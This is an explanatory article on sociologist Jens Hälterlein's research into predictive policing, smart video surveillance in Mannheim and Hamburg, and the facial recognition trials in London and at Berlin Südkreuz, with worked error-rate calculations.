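# Jens Hälterlein on AI surveillance, facial recognition and security research

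## Hälterlein's work and the ideas behind it

Jens Hälterlein is a German sociologist who studies security technologies such as software that analyses camera images, programs that forecast burglaries, facial recognition and, more recently, military drones. He works in science and technology studies (STS), which examines how technology and society shape each other. Much of his writing concerns the stage when companies, ministries and police forces make large claims for unproven technologies. He openly criticises many of those claims. In the German civil liberties journal Bürgerrechte & Polizei/CILIP (*CILIP 134*, 2024), he called for an extensive ban on facial recognition.

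### Career and main publications

Hälterlein studied sociology, political science and philosophy, mostly at Jena, and his early publications deal with consumer society and its critics. He turned to surveillance later. According to his CV at Freiburg's Center for Security and Society, he was at the University of Potsdam from 2011 to 2013, working on the sociological part of MuViT, a project on pattern recognition and video tracking funded by the federal research ministry. From 2013 to 2015 he was at the Technical University of Berlin, working on VideoSense, an EU project on video analytics intended to respect privacy. He then moved to Freiburg, where he worked on volunteers in disaster response and, after a year at Hagen, led a project on AI and civil security.

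He has since joined the media studies department at Paderborn University, where he works with the media sociologist Jutta Weber. Weber heads a research network on autonomous weapons. According to Paderborn University's *Meaningful Human Control* (2024), the network started in April 2022 with about €2.25 million from the same ministry. Hälterlein and Weber organised a conference on AI weapons and responsibility in May 2024. His author profile at the Berliner Gazette lists drone swarms and the ethical regulation of military AI as his current subjects.

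The publication list at Paderborn University runs to 53 items between 2006 and 2025. These are the main ones on security and AI:

- 2013: "Privacy Issues in Public Discourse", on the German debate about smart CCTV, with Norma Möllers, who included it in her Potsdam dissertation.
- 2015: a chapter with Möllers on conflicting interpretations of automated video surveillance, and a practical guide to the technology with a larger group.
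- 2018: "Predictive Security Technologies", a special issue of the *European Journal for Security Research*, which he edited with L. Ostermeier.
- 2020: an article in the journal *Behemoth* on AI forecasts of security-relevant events.
- 2021: "Epistemologies of predictive policing", in *Big Data & Society*.
- 2022: "Technological Expectations and the Making of Europe", in *Science & Technology Studies*.
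- 2023: two handbook chapters, *The use of AI in domestic security practices* (ten pages in the *Handbook of Critical Studies of Artificial Intelligence*) and *Facial Recognition in Law Enforcement* (for an Oxford handbook on how sociologists study machine learning).
- 2024: the CILIP article, a paper on Germany's national AI strategy, and an article with Weber on human control of autonomous weapons.
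- 2025: an article on swarming in military robotics.

The Oxford chapter is Hälterlein's broadest work on facial recognition. In it he explains how the technology works, how evaluators measure its accuracy, why the human operator matters to the result, and where technical remedies for bias reach their limits.

### What STS asks of a security technology

An STS researcher studying a camera system wants to know how often it is right, as an engineer would, but also who said it would be right, whom they persuaded, what money followed, and what operators do with the output. In *Technological Expectations and the Making of Europe*, Hälterlein explains why such claims matter. Even before anyone has evidence that a technology works, expectations about it can attract investment, push designers towards some options and away from others, sway public acceptance, and give governments grounds for research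 programmes and laws.

A *security promise* is a claim, made without proof, that a technology will make people safer. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, vendors advertised facial recognition as a way to prevent the next attack, although the systems of that decade performed poorly outside controlled conditions.

A *sociotechnical imaginary* is a widely shared, publicly promoted picture of a desirable future that people expect to reach through technology. The term comes from Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who tied it to the state. Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) explain in *Talking AI into Being* that they did so because a government can put budgets and regulations behind its vision of the future. Hälterlein's example is the "Atomic Age" of the 1950s, in which nuclear power was going to replace every other source of energy and bring peace and prosperity. Six European states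 used that picture to justify founding Euratom, their common nuclear energy organisation. An imaginary can leave institutions behind even if it is wrong about the future. The fuel shortage the six states feared never arrived, and most observers think Euratom failed to build a common nuclear industry, but its treaty is still in force.

*Technological determinism* is the view that a technology's social effects follow from its technical properties alone. People reason this way when they conclude from a high accuracy figure that a railway station will be safer, or when critics conclude from a low one that the system will change nothing. In the CILIP article, Hälterlein adopts the surveillance scholar David Lyon's warning against this view and attributes the effects to the interaction between people and machine.

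*Technological solutionism* means treating social problems, including those that technology causes, as solvable by more technology. For example, a developer might learn that facial recognition makes more mistakes with Black women, collect more photographs of Black women for training, and consider the problem of discriminatory policing solved.

### Smart cameras and faces

*Smart video surveillance*, also called "smart CCTV" or "intelligent video analytics", uses software to search camera images for objects, behaviour or persons. In the same CILIP issue, Norbert Pütter and Eric Töpfer give two German examples, neither of which requires identifying people. Bavarian police may use pattern recognition to look for objects, and police in Baden-Württemberg may use it to look for behaviour that points to a crime.

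*Facial recognition* software scores how similar two face images are, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which it reports a possible match. In *verification*, the software compares one face with one stored image to confirm a claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. In *identification*, it compares one face with every image in a database to find out who the person is. AlgorithmWatch (2023) describes identification in a station or supermarket, where the system compares everyone on camera with pictures of wanted people to pick a few individuals out of the crowd.

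The difference affects how often errors occur. If a system wrongly matches two different people once in 100,000 comparisons, that is excellent for a phone. But if it compares each passer-by with a list of 1,000 wanted persons, and the comparisons are independent, every innocent passer-by has a 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1000, or about 1%, chance of at least one wrong match. Good performance on a phone is therefore weak evidence of good performance in a station, where poor light and turned heads can cause further errors.

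### A worked case: how police forecast crime

Predictive policing, the use of statistical software to estimate where crimes are likely or who is likely to commit them, illustrates Hälterlein's approach. He explained the procedure to Völzing in *Forecasts for the Police* (2017), an interview for the University of Freiburg, when several German states were trying it out. The program analyzes police records of past break-ins using near-repeat theory, a criminological idea which holds that professional burglaries occur close together in time and space. It then calculates the probability of further break-ins in a limited area over a short period and displays the result on a map. Police send extra patrols to the marked areas, which leaves fewer for everywhere else.

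He thought the technology overrated. The positive evaluations came from its users, the state criminal investigation offices, and a real fall in burglary could have many causes. When the Max Planck Institute in Freiburg published the outside study he was waiting for, it also stressed how hard it was to draw robust conclusions about the software's effect on burglary.

Some evidence does favour hot spots policing, the practice of concentrating officers where crime is already high. Reinhart and Greenhouse, in *Self-exciting point processes with spatial covariates* (2017), cite a meta-analysis in which it reduced crime significantly. That result supports sending patrols to high-crime places, but it doesn't show that forecasting software identifies those places better than an ordinary crime map.

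Four years later, Hälterlein moved from asking whether forecasts work to asking what sort of knowledge they are. *Epistemologies of predictive policing* (2021) distinguishes three epistemologies, or ways of producing knowledge and deciding what counts as knowledge: mathematical social science, social physics and machine learning. He argues that they have different consequences. They can confirm or alter criminology's standing within criminal justice, and they direct police attention to some crimes and criminals while leaving out others. They also differ in whether they meet the demand that predictions make sense, and in whether they let professionals understand the system they are supposed to rely on or turn it into a black box.

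Risk terrain modelling, which other researchers have described, is a fair example of **mathematical social science**. It combines the locations of recorded crimes with features of the surroundings, on the theory that certain places make certain crimes easier. Its developer Joel Caplan gave The Markup (2023) the example of an analyst who enters a handful of carjackings and finds that they all happened at petrol stations near motorway ramps and next to bus stops. An officer can see at once why, since the ramp is the way out. The method suits crimes with a strong tie to place, and Newark used it for aggravated assaults.

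*Quantifying the Effect of Socio-Economic Predictors and Built Environment on Mental Health* (2022) presents risk terrain modelling as a natural answer to the known problem that forecasts from biased police records can make racial bias worse. This seems too hopeful, because the model still learns which features are risky from recorded crimes.

For **social physics** the obvious candidate is PredPol, a Californian product that went on sale in 2012. Its mathematicians borrowed a method from seismology, on the idea that crimes set off further crimes nearby as earthquakes set off aftershocks. Benbouzid, in *Values and Consequences in Predictive Machine Evaluation*, gives the formula:

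λ(x, y, t) = μ(x, y) + Σ g(x − xᵢ, y − yᵢ, t − tᵢ, Mᵢ)

Here λ is the risk at a place (x, y) and time t, and μ is the background risk of that place, which stays constant over time. The function g is the extra risk that an earlier event i adds, which depends on the event's magnitude M and on how far away and how long ago it happened. The sum runs over all earlier events. The model needs only data on past events and uses none on poverty, street lighting or bus stops.

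That limits it to crimes that cluster and repeat. According to *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* (2017), burglars often return to the same area, and some shootings provoke retaliation soon afterwards, typically within a few hundred metres. Police can easily understand the aftershock idea, but they could not check PredPol's calculation because the company kept its source code secret.

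To get around the secrecy, Benbouzid asked David Marsan, the French seismologist whose algorithm had inspired PredPol, to run it on the open Chicago crime data that the Californians had used in one of their own papers. Marsan then doubted that the method could beat a simple hotspot map. In his best model, the aftershock part contributed only 1.7% to explaining future events. But the 2017 review reports a test by George Mohler, one of PredPol's mathematicians, in which the full model's daily predictions outperformed both fixed hotspots alone and near-repeats alone. Both results could be right, since a small term can still improve a daily ranking slightly. However, PredPol was selling more than a slight improvement under the slogan "More Than A Hotspot Tool".

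**Machine learning** does not require a theory of crime. The program receives a large set of past records and adjusts itself until its output fits them. It can use any information that improves the forecast. According to the same review, for example, disorderly conduct and public drunkenness have proved useful for forecasting serious violence. The approach is therefore not confined to crimes that repeat nearby, and with personal data it can extend to individuals. It is also the hardest for police to understand, because a pattern may predict well without anyone being able to explain why. In 2017 Hälterlein insisted that predictive policing was pure statistics and had nothing to do with AI, but by 2021 he included machine learning among his three types.

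### Are the three types distinct?

The categories don't work well for sorting products, since PredPol alone belongs in all of them. Its equation comes from statistical physics, its justification comes from criminologists' work on repeat burglary, and Marsan describes its way of fitting the equation to data as "a little like a neural network", because the model finds its own form. Later models also combine the approaches. Reinhart and Greenhouse add features of place to the aftershock model, which joins PredPol's approach to that of risk terrain modelling. *Spatio-Temporal-Network Point Processes for Modeling Crime Events with Landmarks* (2024) describes other extensions that include the type of crime and the text of reports.

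Other scholars classify the methods differently or doubt that classifying them is useful. Egbert, Esposito and Heimstädt distinguish two variants of police software by how opaque each is to its users. Lally (2021) is blunter in his title, *'It makes almost no difference which algorithm you use'*. If that is right, a typology of methods misses the differences that matter.

The Marsan episode suggests that Hälterlein's distinction is better applied to people and their purposes than to algorithms. Marsan and the PredPol team had nearly the same method and the same data, yet they disagreed about what they had learned. Marsan wanted to understand how events trigger one another, so a contribution of 1.7% was a disappointment. The PredPol team wanted a prediction that police could act on. This is an epistemological difference, because it concerns what counts as knowledge, but it can't be identified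 from the algorithm alone. The black box didn't come from the algorithm either. PredPol's equation had been published, but trade secrecy kept police and the public from checking the product.

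## Smart video surveillance and the public research behind it

PredPol was a private company's product, but the state has played a larger part in developing smart video surveillance in Germany. Since 2007, it has paid universities, research institutes and firms to do this work. Hälterlein came to the subject through this funding. He worked at Potsdam on MuViT, a project whose purpose was to accompany engineers while they developed the software.

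### Where the money came from

The federal research ministry started its programme, Research for Civil Security, in 2007, partly in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. A fourth edition runs from 2024 to 2029. The EU set up its own funding line at about the same time. Contributors to the 2024 issue of Bürgerrechte & Polizei/CILIP take the following sums from the ministry and from the European Commission's project database:

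| Programme | Period | Money for security research |
|---|---|---|
| German Research for Civil Security | from 2007 to early 2024 | over €900 million |
| EU Seventh Framework Programme | 2007–2013 | €1.3 billion |
| EU Horizon 2020 | 2014–2020 | €1.6 billion |
| EU Horizon Europe | 2021–2027 | €1.6 billion |

These sums also cover border drones, port security and crisis management, so the share that went into video analysis is much smaller.

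Both programmes were meant to build an industry as well as fight crime. The European Commission's enterprise department ran security research until 2014, when the department for migration and home affairs took over. The German ministry requires grant holders to turn their results into marketable products or patents, and to involve medium-sized companies and future users such as the police. Möllers's Potsdam dissertation, *Forschen im Kontext von Videoüberwachung* (2015), adds that the ministry had an offshoot of the Association of German Engineers judge the applications, rather than university peers. The ministry expected video surveillance projects to produce technical solutions to crime and make surveillance work more efficient.

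### What the developers did with it

Möllers followed one of these projects for two years. Its members were building a system to recognise "dangerous" behaviour in near real time and alert a guard. Between 25 and 30 people took part at various times. About half worked at universities, and the others included staff from an IT firm and a consultancy, and two officers from state criminal police offices.

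The researchers didn't want to define types of dangerous behaviour and write them into the software, though she had expected to watch them do so. They felt unqualified to say what counts as deviant, found the practical problems of surveillance uninteresting for their disciplines, and did not want to be responsible for such decisions.

Telling the ministry this would have been risky, because a bad evaluation could end the funding. Instead, the researchers picked problems that belonged to their existing research but that a funder could also see as security problems, and they kept quiet about poor commercial prospects. Möllers calls this *tailoring*. In "forward-tailoring", researchers fit their topic to the funding call when they write the application. In "reverse-tailoring", they discover during the project that the problem they promised to solve is no use to their discipline, so they replace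 it with one they can work on and keep adjusting it to resemble what the ministry paid for. Reverse-tailoring took them far more effort.

At first the researchers asked the two police officers for their expertise. From about the halfway point, the officers no longer came to project meetings, and the researchers called on them mainly as an audience for demonstrations of the prototype. In this case, a rule meant to guarantee a practical product did not keep the officers involved in developing it.

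Möllers says that one can't generalise from a single case study, but hers is a reason to be cautious about inferring a programme's results from its aims. Most of the doctoral students were also uneasy about contributing to state surveillance, which doesn't fit the idea of engineers eager to build a surveillance state.

The researchers treated data protection differently. They never disputed that they had to respect it, and they designed the system to delete personal data immediately after analysis. However, they left final responsibility for it to the project's lawyers.

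### A debate about privacy and little else

The 2013 article "Privacy Issues in Public Discourse" helps to explain why this demand got into the design. Möllers and Hälterlein examined how the German public debate about smart CCTV defined privacy, and what that meant for the technology. They searched with 34 keyword combinations, found about 400 articles, and kept 117 documents from 2006 to 2010: 44 newspaper articles, 8 parliamentary documents and 65 texts from blogs and online magazines. For each passage they recorded the problem described, who was blamed for it, the proposed solution, who was supposed to carry it out, and the values invoked.

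Three of the four recurring arguments favoured smart CCTV: it could control crime and terrorism, it could make up for the short attention spans and high cost of the people who watch ordinary CCTV, and it could predict mass panic, which human staff cannot. The fourth argument was that it threatened personal liberty.

When writers explained that threat, they nearly always meant breaches of data protection rules. In Germany, these rules protect "informational self-determination", a person's right to decide whether to disclose personal data and how others may use it. Liberty is a much wider idea, since a camera system could delete every image on time and still send the police to the same group of young men every evening.

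Möllers and Hälterlein had expected objections about discrimination by race, sex or age, and about what automation would do to security staff, but they found neither. Hardly anyone questioned whether technology should be used to regulate crime at all. Even critics who pointed out that ordinary CCTV had failed to prevent crime concluded only that such poor results did not justify the loss of privacy.

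They argue that privacy therefore became a condition for approving smart CCTV instead of a reason to reject it. Once programmers have turned deletion rules into code and the ministry has required projects to include a privacy expert, the critics have little left to object to. Their criticism may therefore have helped the technology advance.

I trust the study's description more than its explanation because the sample leaves out documents from campaign groups and trade unions, where complaints about discrimination or guards' jobs were most likely to appear. The study can therefore show that such complaints had not reached the press, parliament or the blogs, though they may have been made elsewhere. Its 117 documents also can't establish whether an argument about inequality would have stopped anything. The two sociologists call their findings preliminary and ask for comparative and historical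 research.

### The 2015 handbook

MuViT's handbook on the technology, *Intelligente Videoüberwachung* (Koch, Held and colleagues, 2015), covers much more than data protection. Hälterlein and Möllers contributed to the book, which is addressed to research funders, developers, operators and politicians. It first advises them to ask whether anyone should develop or install such a system before asking how, and to keep open the option of deciding against it.

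They also want planners to define what they mean by security. Software that detects when a factory worker has fallen serves operational safety, and doesn't necessarily raise the same problems as software that looks for attackers. They warn against using the threat of terrorism to justify a system, because once the system is legal, operators will use it for other things.

Some of the advice depends on how the software works. The software cleans up the image, extracts a few features such as shapes or movements, and sorts them into categories. In a rule-based system, experts write down what the software should look for. In a supervised statistical system, people choose and label examples, such as videos of aggressive behaviour, and the software is adjusted to fit them. Koch and colleagues tell evaluators to look closely at the features the last steps rely on, since a system that classifies gestures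 raises different problems from one that tracks people's paths across a square.

They also distinguish *automatic* systems, which determine the response to a detection without human input, from *automated* ones, which alert a person who then decides. In their view, though, an automated system may already have narrowed what that person can decide.

The handbook applies this to three invented cases: a shopping centre, a factory and a market square with a reputation for drug dealing and assaults. In the square, software looks for fights, people lying on the ground and the typical movements of a drug deal. An operator checks each hit and sends a patrol if necessary. Koch and colleagues noted that no German state body was using such technology and that the law would probably not allow it. By the end of 2018, Mannheim had the cameras and a law that allowed the technology.

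### Does accompanying research change anything?

The handbook came out of *accompanying research* (Begleitforschung), the social, legal and ethical studies that funders pay for alongside the development of a technology. In the CILIP issue, Arzt, Heesen and colleagues see some value in such research, because critics who join a project early can point out legal limits while the design can still change and bring their doubts to a wider public.

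However, Arzt and colleagues think the present arrangement makes this unlikely. Engineers often make the main technical choices before the project starts and before anyone has studied the consequences. Researchers who depend on grants may worry that a reputation for being "too critical" will keep them out of the next application. The funding rules also don't allow for the conclusion that the police should not use the technology at all. Arzt and colleagues propose a paid preliminary phase before the full application, a real option to stop a project, publication of all results, and a say for the people the technology would affect. Without these changes, they warn, accompanying research risks serving only as cover for the projects.

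Eric Töpfer judges the EU programmes more harshly. He reports that ethics teams in Horizon 2020 mostly worked in isolation, that their partners distrusted them, and that they had no real influence on the technical work. In LAGO, a €6.5 million project on sharing data for police research, one university handles the ethics for a consortium of nearly 30 partners.

The project that Möllers observed suggests that the critics are mostly right, but also that legal requirements can both change a technology and make it more acceptable. In this case, the requirements led the system to delete personal data, which also made it easier to approve, but they did not change its purpose.

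MuViT's researchers could ask the more basic question, perhaps because theirs was a separate project run by four universities rather than a small work package within another project. But they had no power to stop anything, and their handbook appeared two years after the funding ended.

### Mannheim

A Baden-Württemberg law from November 2017 lets police use software to look for criminal behaviour only. Mannheim's system started at the city's main station on 3 December 2018. Hauck and Pietsch said in *Videoüberwachung in Mannheim*, a presentation by the city and the police, that no market-ready product existed. The police had just signed a contract with an institute of Fraunhofer, Germany's large applied research organisation, to develop the institute's experimental software further. The police planned 76 cameras at 29 locations, without facial recognition.

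They justified the software by saying that people miss things on screens and that the police have too few people to watch the screens. They justified cameras in general partly by pointing to street crime in the city centre, which rose from 1,411 recorded offences in 2014 to 2,008 in 2016. But the same chart gives little support for cameras as the remedy. Offences peaked at 2,093 in 2003, during an earlier Mannheim camera scheme that ran from 2001 to 2007. The number fell to 1,246 by 2007 and then stayed between about 1,200 and 1,400 for seven years without the scheme.

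The software reduces each person to a stick figure and tracks the main points of the body. Tabea Louis and Johannes Ebenau write that the version used in Hamburg compares these movements with its training examples, first to classify the behaviour as suspicious or not, and then to estimate the probability of particular activities. Unusual clothing, awkward camera angles and overlapping bodies in a crowd commonly cause errors.

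The training examples are themselves a problem. Real fights in front of the cameras are rare, so the Mannheim police stage them. At a workshop, officers said which behaviour they considered conspicuous, and the developers turned their answers into a script for filming. The software has therefore learned from acted scenes of behaviour that police officers find suspicious.

Markus Müller of Fraunhofer told AlgorithmWatch that officers initially switched the function off because it flagged so many movements (*In Mannheim, an automated system reports hugs to the police*). Later it mistook hugs for strangling. Müller did not think this was necessarily a fault, since a stranger's hug can be unwanted and an officer should take a look. This is a fair argument for having a human check the alerts, but a weak defence of the software, because if a wrong alert also counts as useful, it is hard to say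 what would count as a failure.

A proper evaluation would have to report at least how many real assaults the software detects, how many false alerts it produces per camera per hour, and how response times compare with and without it. Nearly eight years after the start, Constanze Kurz (2026) wrote in *10.000 Filme für ein Hallelujah* that there was still no evidence of what such software achieves. By then the police had made 2,000 training films and wanted 10,000. Her article is a commentary for netzpolitik.org, a news site that campaigns for digital rights, but the continued testing supports her point.

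### Hamburg's Hansaplatz

Hamburg began testing the same technology in July 2023 on the Hansaplatz, a square near the main station where homeless people, drug users and sex workers spend time. According to the city's government, the software looks for people lying down, falling, staggering, kicking, hitting, shoving or jostling, and for aggressive or defensive postures.

Lying down and staggering are not crimes, and a local alliance, Bündnis Hansaplatz, objects that treating them as suspicious will further stigmatise homelessness and drug use. Möllers and Hälterlein had looked for this kind of objection in the debate of 2006 to 2010 but not found it. The stick figures do not resolve it, because they hide a person's face and skin colour but still show that the person is lying on the pavement.

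Somebody who has collapsed does need help quickly. Under the handbook's distinction, an alert that brings an ambulance serves safety, but one that brings a patrol with the power to order people off the square may serve another purpose. Louis and Ebenau expect patrols, given Hamburg's long record of identity checks and expulsions in the area. Their fear is well founded but unconfirmed, since they present no figures on who triggers alerts or what officers do next.

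The official reasons for watching the square have changed. In 2007 the stated aim was to reduce crime. The city took the cameras down in 2009, before a promised evaluation, and in 2010 a study of similar cameras on the Reeperbahn found no reduction in crime. When cameras returned in 2019, officials spoke of solving crimes and making people feel safer. With the software, the aims became to intervene faster and save on staff. After three months the police declared the test a success and moved on to a two-year follow-up project, with plans for more cameras around the station.

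### Expansion in 2026

Other cities are still interested in the technology despite the weak evidence. Schwarzbeck's *Hier wird die Überwachung getestet, die so viele Städte wollen* (2025) reports that it was working badly when he visited Mannheim, but that many cities wanted it. The mayor of Pforzheim wanted cameras for his town centre and asked the federal research minister for support. According to the Pforzheimer Zeitung's *Keine Fördergelder für KI-Kameras* (2026), he got no money because the city counts as too safe.

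Berlin went ahead with smart video surveillance in October 2026. Schwarzbeck (2026) reports in *Kreisverkehr der Kontrolle* that software now checks the behaviour of everyone in view of 30 cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a busy junction in Kreuzberg, and that lying down is again among the behaviours it has to detect.

The city of Mannheim and the police had promised a restricted system without facial recognition. In May 2026, Schwarzbeck's *Kameras sollen prüfen, wer und wie brav du bist* described plans by Baden-Württemberg's new coalition of Greens and Christian Democrats to combine behaviour detection with facial recognition, starting with a pilot in Mannheim and two other cities.

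## Facial recognition in police trials in Berlin and London

In a 2024 article in Bürgerrechte & Polizei/CILIP, Hälterlein disputes that facial recognition software works on a busy street. Baden-Württemberg's plan to add it to Mannheim's cameras makes sense only if it does. In the first half of the article, he argues that facial recognition has improved greatly in laboratory tests but not much in police use. His main evidence is two trials, one in London and one at Berlin's Südkreuz station.

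### How the promise came back

Facial recognition began as a mathematical research problem, and US military and security agencies paid for much of the work. Vendors' promises after September 2001 soon proved hard to keep, because systems that reliably matched two good pictures did far worse with pictures from everyday surroundings. The planners of the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City rejected the technology, although the security debate was at its height.

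Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office tried facial recognition as a search tool in Mainz in 2006. The European Crime Prevention Network's account of the project, *Biometric face recognition as a police search tool*, concludes that such searches were technically possible, but that lighting and quick movements considerably affected recognition.

Facial recognition revived in the 2010s with neural networks. In his 2023 Oxford handbook chapter, Hälterlein covers an older technique, eigenfaces, and the convolutional neural networks that followed. An eigenface program represents each face as a mixture of standard patterns calculated from a set of photographs, then compares the mixtures. A convolutional network learns which features to extract. It turns each face into a list of numbers, and training adjusts the network until two pictures of the same person produce similar lists.

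Training a facial recognition system takes an enormous number of photographs. Until the early 2010s, developers often had to ask volunteers or colleagues to pose, but then they began collecting faces from the internet. The best-known case is the US company Clearview AI, which gathered about three billion images without the knowledge of the people in them. (Hälterlein's article gives the figure as three billion people, and dates the discovery of the collection to 2002 instead of 2020.) Facebook's users helped train its system by tagging their friends.

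Hälterlein accepts that facial recognition algorithms have improved. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has compared them since 2000. In 2010, the best one identified 92% of the people in police mugshots from a database of 1.6 million images. By 2018, the best algorithms could match a profile picture to a frontal one about as accurately as their predecessors had matched two frontal ones a decade earlier. He doubts that these gains carry over to use in public spaces.

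### Two error rates and a threshold

Judging a live system requires at least two numbers. The *hit rate* is the share of wanted people passing the camera whom the system flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of other passers-by whom it flags. The hit rate is not enough on its own, because a useless system that flagged every passer-by would have a hit rate of 100%.

The software only produces similarity scores, so the operators have to choose a threshold. A wanted man who walks past with his head turned might score 0.72 against his own photograph, while an innocent man who resembles him scores 0.68. At a threshold of 0.6 the system flags both men, at 0.7 it flags only the wanted man, and at 0.75 it flags neither. Raising the threshold therefore reduces false alarms but increases misses. Hälterlein calls the choice arbitrary, which goes a little too far, since operators can weigh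 the harm of one error against the harm of the other.

An officer who receives an alert wants to know a third number, the chance that it is correct. If p is the share of wanted persons in the crowd, H the hit rate and F the false positive rate, then:

share of alerts that are correct = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

Very few people passing through a railway station are on the watchlist, so the false positive rate matters much more than the hit rate. Even a small false positive rate applies to nearly everybody who walks past.

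Hälterlein adds that mistakes also arise from the interaction between people and software. He draws on psychological research into *automation bias*, people's tendency to trust a system's output over their own judgement. In an error of *commission*, an officer accepts a wrong alert and stops an innocent person. In an error of *omission*, the officer overlooks a wanted person because the system gave no alert. A low threshold makes errors of commission more likely because it produces more wrong alerts, while a high threshold makes errors of omission more likely.

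The argument about commission is the stronger of the two. An officer with a list of 2,000 names would miss almost all of them in a crowd anyway, so a system that gives no alert is often no worse than having no system. It is worse if officers stop looking around because they are watching the screen.

### London: 42 alerts

The Metropolitan Police tried live facial recognition ten times between 2016 and 2019. Hälterlein reports that in one of these trials the system flagged 42 passers-by, officers rejected 16 of the matches, and 8 of the 22 people they stopped had been correctly identified.

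Hälterlein's numbers are correct, but they come from six deployments. Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, describe two days in Stratford, two in Soho and two in Romford, from June 2018 to February 2019. The system produced 46 matches, of which Fussey and Murray excluded three made before the street teams were in place and one that flagged the same man a second time. Officers tried to stop 26 people and stopped 22. Most of the other four, who are missing from Hälterlein's summary, got lost in the crowd.

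He also writes that the police commissioned the study. The police gave the researchers access, but a separate research project on human rights and technology funded it.

The same 42 alerts support very different percentages:

| What one counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts confirmed by an identity check | 8 of 42 | 19.0% |
| Stops that found the right person | 8 of 22 | 36.4% |
| Stops that found the wrong person | 14 of 22 | 63.6% |
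| Alerts rejected by officers at the screen | 16 of 42 | 38.1% |

The press used the first row for a headline. Thompson (2019) reported in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* that the system was 81% inaccurate and that the police attacked the findings. The police had seen a draft and declined to use their right of reply. But the other 19% is only the share of alerts confirmed as correct. Nobody checked the identity of the 16 people whom officers rejected as mismatches or the four who disappeared. If all 20 had been correct matches, the share would be 28 of 42, or two thirds. That is very unlikely, since some mismatches were obvious from age or sex, but the true figure could be above 19%.

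The police preferred to divide the false alerts by all the faces scanned, which is the usual false positive rate, and called the result tiny. The cameras normally scanned thousands of faces an hour. If they had scanned 20,000 people in total, for example, and all 34 unconfirmed alerts had been wrong, the rate would have been 0.17%. Both sides' figures could be correct, because the police figure measures a passer-by's risk of being wrongly flagged, while the 8 of 22 describes what happens when officers act on an alert.

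Neither number is a hit rate, because calculating one would require knowing how many wanted people walked past unnoticed. The police did keep a second, "blue" list with pictures of officers and technical staff, which they used to monitor the system's performance.

The trial supports Hälterlein's point about commission better than his summary suggests. Officers judged 26 matches credible, and of the 22 they could check, 14 were wrong. Fussey and Murray call human judgement of the matches extremely unreliable and describe a presumption to intervene. But the officers rejected more than a third of the alerts and became slightly more sceptical in the later deployments, so they did not treat the system as infallible. Without a comparison group, we can't tell from the trial whether they trusted the computer too much or were bad at comparing strangers' faces, as many people are.

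A correct match could still lead to a questionable stop. Officers compiled the watchlists by hand from several databases, and some entries were out of date. The system flagged some people for serious offences that the courts had already dealt with, and officers then arrested them for lesser offences that would probably not have put them on the watchlist.

### Südkreuz: where the 80% comes from

The Berlin trial was better suited to measuring accuracy. From August 2017 to July 2018, the Federal Police ran three commercial systems at Südkreuz station and searched for about 300 volunteers. Each carried a transponder, so the police knew when a volunteer had passed a camera and could count the misses. The first six-month phase used good photographs of the volunteers, and the second used poorer images taken from the station's own cameras.

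Hälterlein contrasts the official accuracy of 80% with hit rates between 12% and 65.8% for the individual systems. He takes the hit rates from *Imminent dystopia* (Eireiner 2020), a study of German media coverage of the trial. Eireiner took them from the Chaos Computer Club, a hacker association that campaigns against surveillance, and gives them for the year-long trial without separating its two halves.

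These figures conflict with those in the Federal Police's final report, as Left Party members of parliament quoted it in the Bundestag's *Ergebnisse des Pilotprojekts zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin Südkreuz* (2018). The MPs give an average hit rate of 68.5% for the individual systems in the first phase, which is impossible if the best of the three systems reached 65.8%. The two sets of figures must cover different periods or settings, or somebody copied one of them wrongly.

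In the first phase, the combination of all three systems found 76.7% of the volunteers. It exceeded 80%, the official figure, only in the second phase, and only in what the police called OR mode, in which an alert from any one system was enough. Hälterlein is right that it took a combination of systems to reach 80%, but neither he nor Eireiner mentions that the figure holds only for the second phase.

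The second phase may also have been easier because the systems had to recognise people in pictures from the same cameras that had supplied the stored images. The government replied that other stations have similar cameras, so it saw no effect on the result. That answer is weak, because the stored images also had the same angles and lighting as the test pictures from Südkreuz, and testing with pictures from another station would have been a simple way to check.

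The volunteers also had a reason to be recognised. Eireiner reports that each received a €25 Amazon voucher and that the most frequent passers-by could win prizes such as an Apple Watch. Someone on the run is less likely than a volunteer to look into a camera. The police gave the volunteers no instructions on how to behave, but told those who asked to act naturally.

### Does 80% mean too many false alarms?

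Hälterlein then argues that, whatever one thinks of the test, an accuracy of 80% would produce a barely tolerable number of false positives when cameras scan several thousand faces a day. This doesn't follow, because the 80% is a hit rate, the share of wanted people the system finds, and one can't calculate from it how many innocent people the system flags.

The final report gave false positive rates, which the MPs quote, of 0.67% for the combined system in the first phase and 0.34% for OR mode in the second. In AND mode, where the systems had to agree, the rate was 0.00018%, but the hit rate fell to about two thirds.

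Suppose that 100,000 people pass the cameras in a day and 10 of them are wanted:

| Combined system | Wanted persons found | Innocent people flagged | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase | about 8 | 670 | about 1% |
| Second phase, OR mode | 8 | 340 | about 2% |
| Second phase, AND mode | 6 or 7 | 0.2 | about 97% |

His conclusion is right for OR mode, although his reasoning is wrong. Officers would have to deal with 340 false alarms to find eight people. In AND mode they would find one or two fewer people and see a false alarm about every five or six days. The hit rate differs by about 15 percentage points between the modes, while the number of false alarms differs by a factor of nearly 1,900, so we can infer almost nothing from the 80% alone about whether the burden is tolerable.

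The AND mode rate of 0.00018% is based on only about four false alarms, since the government counted about 2,010,000 people checked in the second half of the trial. A few more would change the rate considerably. The database was also small, and false alarms rise roughly in proportion to the number of stored faces. With 3,000 wanted persons instead of 300, OR mode would flag about 3,400 innocent people a day in this example, and AND mode about two.

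The government's raw counts mostly agree with the quoted rates. The 6,760 false positives in the second half give a rate of 0.34%, but the 4,397 in the first half, among about 930,000 people, give 0.47% rather than the quoted 0.67%. The government does not explain the difference in its answer.

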